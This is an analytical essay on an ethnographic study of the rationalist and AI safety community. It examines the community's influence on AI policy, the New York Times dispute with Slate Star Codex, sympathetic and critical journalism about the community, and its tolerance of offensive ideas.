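Someone posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, where they received three comments. One reader found the introduction's large blocks of text hard to read, and couldn't find the main takeaway or what new information the paper would provide. The reader cited the site's advice that an abstract should be very short or broken into paragraphs. Moderators have used the same standard to reject a newcomer's post. The person who shared the link explained that it wasn't their paper and apologised for the confusion.

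The paper's thesis is in the abstract, in a sentence that begins "In this paper, we contend", and an academic would recognise it there. A LessWrong reader expects the conclusion first and wants to know what it would change. The claim that "these communities have merged into one epistemic community" may not sound like a finding to someone who already belongs to it. Nobody in the thread discussed whether the claim was true. An academic reviewer might likewise ask for the theoretical framework of a good LessWrong post and never consider its argument.

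### Does the community influence policy?

The study's boldest claim is that members' spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations "ensures their continued input" into the worldwide debate about AI. Ahmed told Hendrix that members' influence on the media and policy had been "extraordinarily effective".

There is good evidence that members of these communities have reached positions where they could have influence. Bordelon's 2023 Politico report, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The fellows were already involved in negotiations over AI rules. The community's vocabulary had spread too. Hendrix mentions that Senator Chuck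 Schumer, at one of his forums on AI, asked everyone in the room for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI causing a catastrophe.

It is much harder to show that any of this changed a decision. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators published a plan for AI policy. Frazier (2024) noted in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the plan made headlines for its focus on innovation, though it also had a section on safeguarding against AI's risks. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, used Ahmed's study to explain SB 1047, a California bill meant to stop AI models from causing mass casualties or enormous financial damage. People with these concerns got the bill written and persuaded the legislature to pass it at the end of August 2024, but the governor vetoed it a month later.

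The timing also makes influence hard to measure. FTX's money and ChatGPT arrived in the same year, and Ahmed told Overthink that ChatGPT's release suddenly worried many people who had been sceptical. Politicians might have started asking about catastrophic risks even if nobody had funded any fellows. Many effective altruists support limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, but so do officials who care mainly about military competition. Wang describes safety as a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for groups with different aims to cooperate around. If two groups want the same export rule for different reasons, a fellow who helped draft it may have made no difference.

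Estimates of effective altruism's presence in AI policy also depend on who is counted. Ahmed met people in effective altruism T-shirts who said they weren't effective altruists and just liked the community. She also saw forum users advise each other not to mention that a project was connected to the movement. Suppose that of 100 people advising on AI policy, 20 have been to an effective altruism event, eight have taken a grant from one of its funders and three use the label. A reporter could accurately give the movement's share as 20%, 8% or 3%. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety, but that figure also depends on who is counted.

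In that interview Ahmed also worried about philanthropists who pay for journalism fellows in major newsrooms, since some of the fellows already share the community's outlook. The concern is reasonable, but funding doesn't always produce friendly coverage. Transformer, for example, has criticized its own funder's circle.

### Reporting from Washington in 2025 and 2026

Later reporters found the fellows still in place. The *Washington Examiner*, a conservative outlet, reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (November 2025) that Horizon had placed a "small army" of them, and that some had at times worked on policies that effective altruists care about. One would expect people hired for their knowledge of AI to work on such policies. To learn whether the fellows changed anything, someone would have to compare offices that received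 a fellow with similar offices that asked for one and didn't get one.

By May 2026 some of the effort had moved to the political right. The *Examiner*'s *From effective altruists to MAGA* traces a campaign called Humans First to effective altruist origins. More than 60 figures loyal to President Trump, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking him to have the most powerful new AI models examined and approved before release. A critical report that the *Examiner* quotes accuses the movement of hiring Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". That may describe the organisers' tactics fairly, but the signatories may have signed because they agreed with the letter.

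If the campaign needed allies like these, the community's own standing evidently wasn't enough. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, also from 2026, makes the related criticism that a technical community focused on human extinction raised the alarm before building a broad coalition. Members had spent years working out which arguments persuaded each other, and those arguments wouldn't always persuade an ordinary voter.

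They also have rich competitors. AI lobbying in Washington reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026). Metcalf had put spending by effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits on congressional fellowships at $10 million a year. By the end of June 2026, the two largest AI political action committees had raised more than $200 million and spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates for Congress, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). These sums make it hard to believe that one small community controls AI policy, though they don't measure influence directly, since a fellow who drafts questions inside a senator's office may matter more than a lobbyist who gets half an hour there.

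The study therefore gives strong evidence of how the community recruits and spreads its ideas, and reporters have since confirmed that its members work close to people in power. It is plausible that they have influenced particular bills and the wording of debates, but neither the study nor the reporting establishes that they shape government AI policy as a whole.

### *The New York Times* and Slate Star Codex

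The best-known quarrel between rationalists and the press began in June 2020, when Cade Metz, a technology reporter at *The New York Times*, was preparing a story about the blog Slate Star Codex. Its author, Scott Alexander, wrote under his real first and middle names but left out his surname. He said Metz had told him that the paper's policy was to print full names. On 23 June Alexander deleted every post and left a statement explaining that he was a psychiatrist who didn't want his patients to know about his life outside work, and that he had received death threats.

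A determined reader could find his surname, because he had published some of the blog's material academically under it. But a patient who searched for the name was less likely to find the blog, and an article in the *Times* would have connected the two for everybody.

Within a few days, more than 6,000 people, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the philosopher Peter Singer, signed a petition against printing the name. The *Times* replied that it didn't comment on what it might publish and aimed to give readers all the accurate and relevant information it could about newsworthy or influential people. A source told *The Verge* that nobody had started writing the story when the blog came down.

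Both sides were defending a norm. Many bloggers believe that a reporter who writes about a pseudonymous author should respect the pseudonym unless the name matters to the story. Journalists believe that the people they cover don't get to choose which facts appear, because reporting would otherwise become publicity. The bloggers had a good argument that the *Times* was being inconsistent, since, as Tobias Hoonhout pointed out in *National Review*, it had recently let a host of the podcast Chapo Trap House keep his pseudonym. Jasper Jackson of the *New Statesman* also struggled to see why the name was essential, but he wanted more than Alexander's word for what had happened.

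Alexander left his job, arranged his work so that he could live with the exposure, and published his surname himself in January 2021. The *Times* ran Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", three weeks later. We therefore can't know whether the paper would have printed the name against his wishes.

The article presented the blog as a way to understand how powerful people in technology think. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had praised the blog as essential reading among "the people inventing the future". The article's most disputed passage concerned Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that discussed race and IQ. Metz wrote that Alexander had aligned himself with Murray in one post and had noted elsewhere that Murray considered Black people genetically less intelligent than white people. Alexander objected that this implied he shared Murray's view of race, when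 the first post had been about poverty. In that post, he had agreed with Murray that many people couldn't simply retrain for better jobs and that a guaranteed basic income might help them.

Alexander was right about this passage. Whatever he thought about race, the post didn't support what the two sentences implied. He also believed that the paper had misrepresented him in retaliation for his protest, which is much harder to prove. The article's broader point, that influential people read a blog where very controversial ideas were patiently considered, was true and worth reporting.

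After disputes like this, members who distrust the press stop talking to it, so reporters rely more on former members and hostile experts. When Metz returned to the subject in August 2025, in *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno Religion*, he quoted the anthropologist Mollie Gleiberman, who said that rationalists and effective altruists had built a rich "ecosystem" to spread and validate their ideology. Her paper, *Effective Altruism*, calls the movement a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. This implies that its leaders secretly intend to promote transhumanism, which shared funding and ideas can't establish.

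### A friendlier book

Tom Chivers, a British science journalist, wrote the best-known sympathetic account, *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019). He had read the rationalists for years and went to California to meet them. Paul Crowley, a software engineer, told him that he didn't expect Chivers's children to die of old age. Later Anna Salamon of CFAR led Chivers through an exercise in which he argued both sides of the question with himself, and he was surprised by how much it upset him. A study of forum posts couldn't have captured that reaction, which helps explain why intelligent people reorganise their lives around an argument that sounds absurd in summary.

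Chivers also examined the accusations that the group is a cult and that it is too friendly to racists, and mostly rejected them. He was open about liking the people he wrote about, and they had good reason to be at their best with him, so his account may be too favorable. In *Call Them Rationalists*, a blogger argues that a magazine writer wins readers' trust by telling the story of his own route into the community. These personal details do win trust, but a writer who has become part of the story also has more to lose by offending the people in it.

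Even an unfriendly writer may learn something by visiting in person. Sam Kriss wrote in *Harper's* in 2026 that he thought Alexander would find it very easy to start a suicide cult, but added that Alexander was "almost comically gentle" in person. A member such as Brennan can get interviews about harmful groups with people who might never have answered a stranger's email.

### Three views of offensive ideas

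Almost everyone who describes rationalists, friendly or not, agrees that they will discuss ideas other people consider offensive. In a 2017 essay quoted in dubsartur's *Weird Internet Communities*, Sarah Constantin, a participant, wrote that the Berkeley community's core value in practice was "unconditional tolerance of weirdos". By this account, members tolerate strange opinions because they have agreed to tolerate strange people. She didn't mean the phrase entirely as praise, since she also thought the word "rationalist" fitted the community less and less.

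Reporters pay more attention to who reads these discussions. In 2013 Alexander published a long rebuttal of neoreaction, a movement whose best-known writer, Curtis Yarvin, believes in natural racial hierarchies. To refute the ideas, Alexander had to explain them clearly, and journalists later cited his essays as a guide to the movement. Members can see this as a service to people who want to argue against Yarvin, but a reporter may worry that it also introduced Yarvin to readers with money and power. In an article quoted on the *Rationalist community* page of Kris Yotam's wiki, Tara Isabella Burton traced the habit of engaging with such ideas to a belief that nothing, including "fear of political incorrectness", should come between people and the world as it really is.

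Ahmed, an ethnographer, was more interested in what members get from such a place. She told Overthink that one of the main things people seemed to want was a community that would take their worries about AI seriously without stigmatising them. Someone whose friends have laughed at them for fearing AI has a personal reason to defend a rule against laughing at ideas. The same rule protects people with much uglier ideas, and members may defend it for them without sharing their views.

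These explanations can all be true, but the word "unconditional" can't be accurate. Habryka admitted excluding awkward people from the Lightcone Offices, and Hamlet was afraid to ask a stupid question. Another interviewee, Adrian, developed his ideas freely, then rewrote them with citations and explicit arguments before posting on LessWrong because he expected rationalists to dismiss them otherwise. Such people may find it safer to post a carefully argued essay on a shocking subject than to ask a simple question about an ordinary one.
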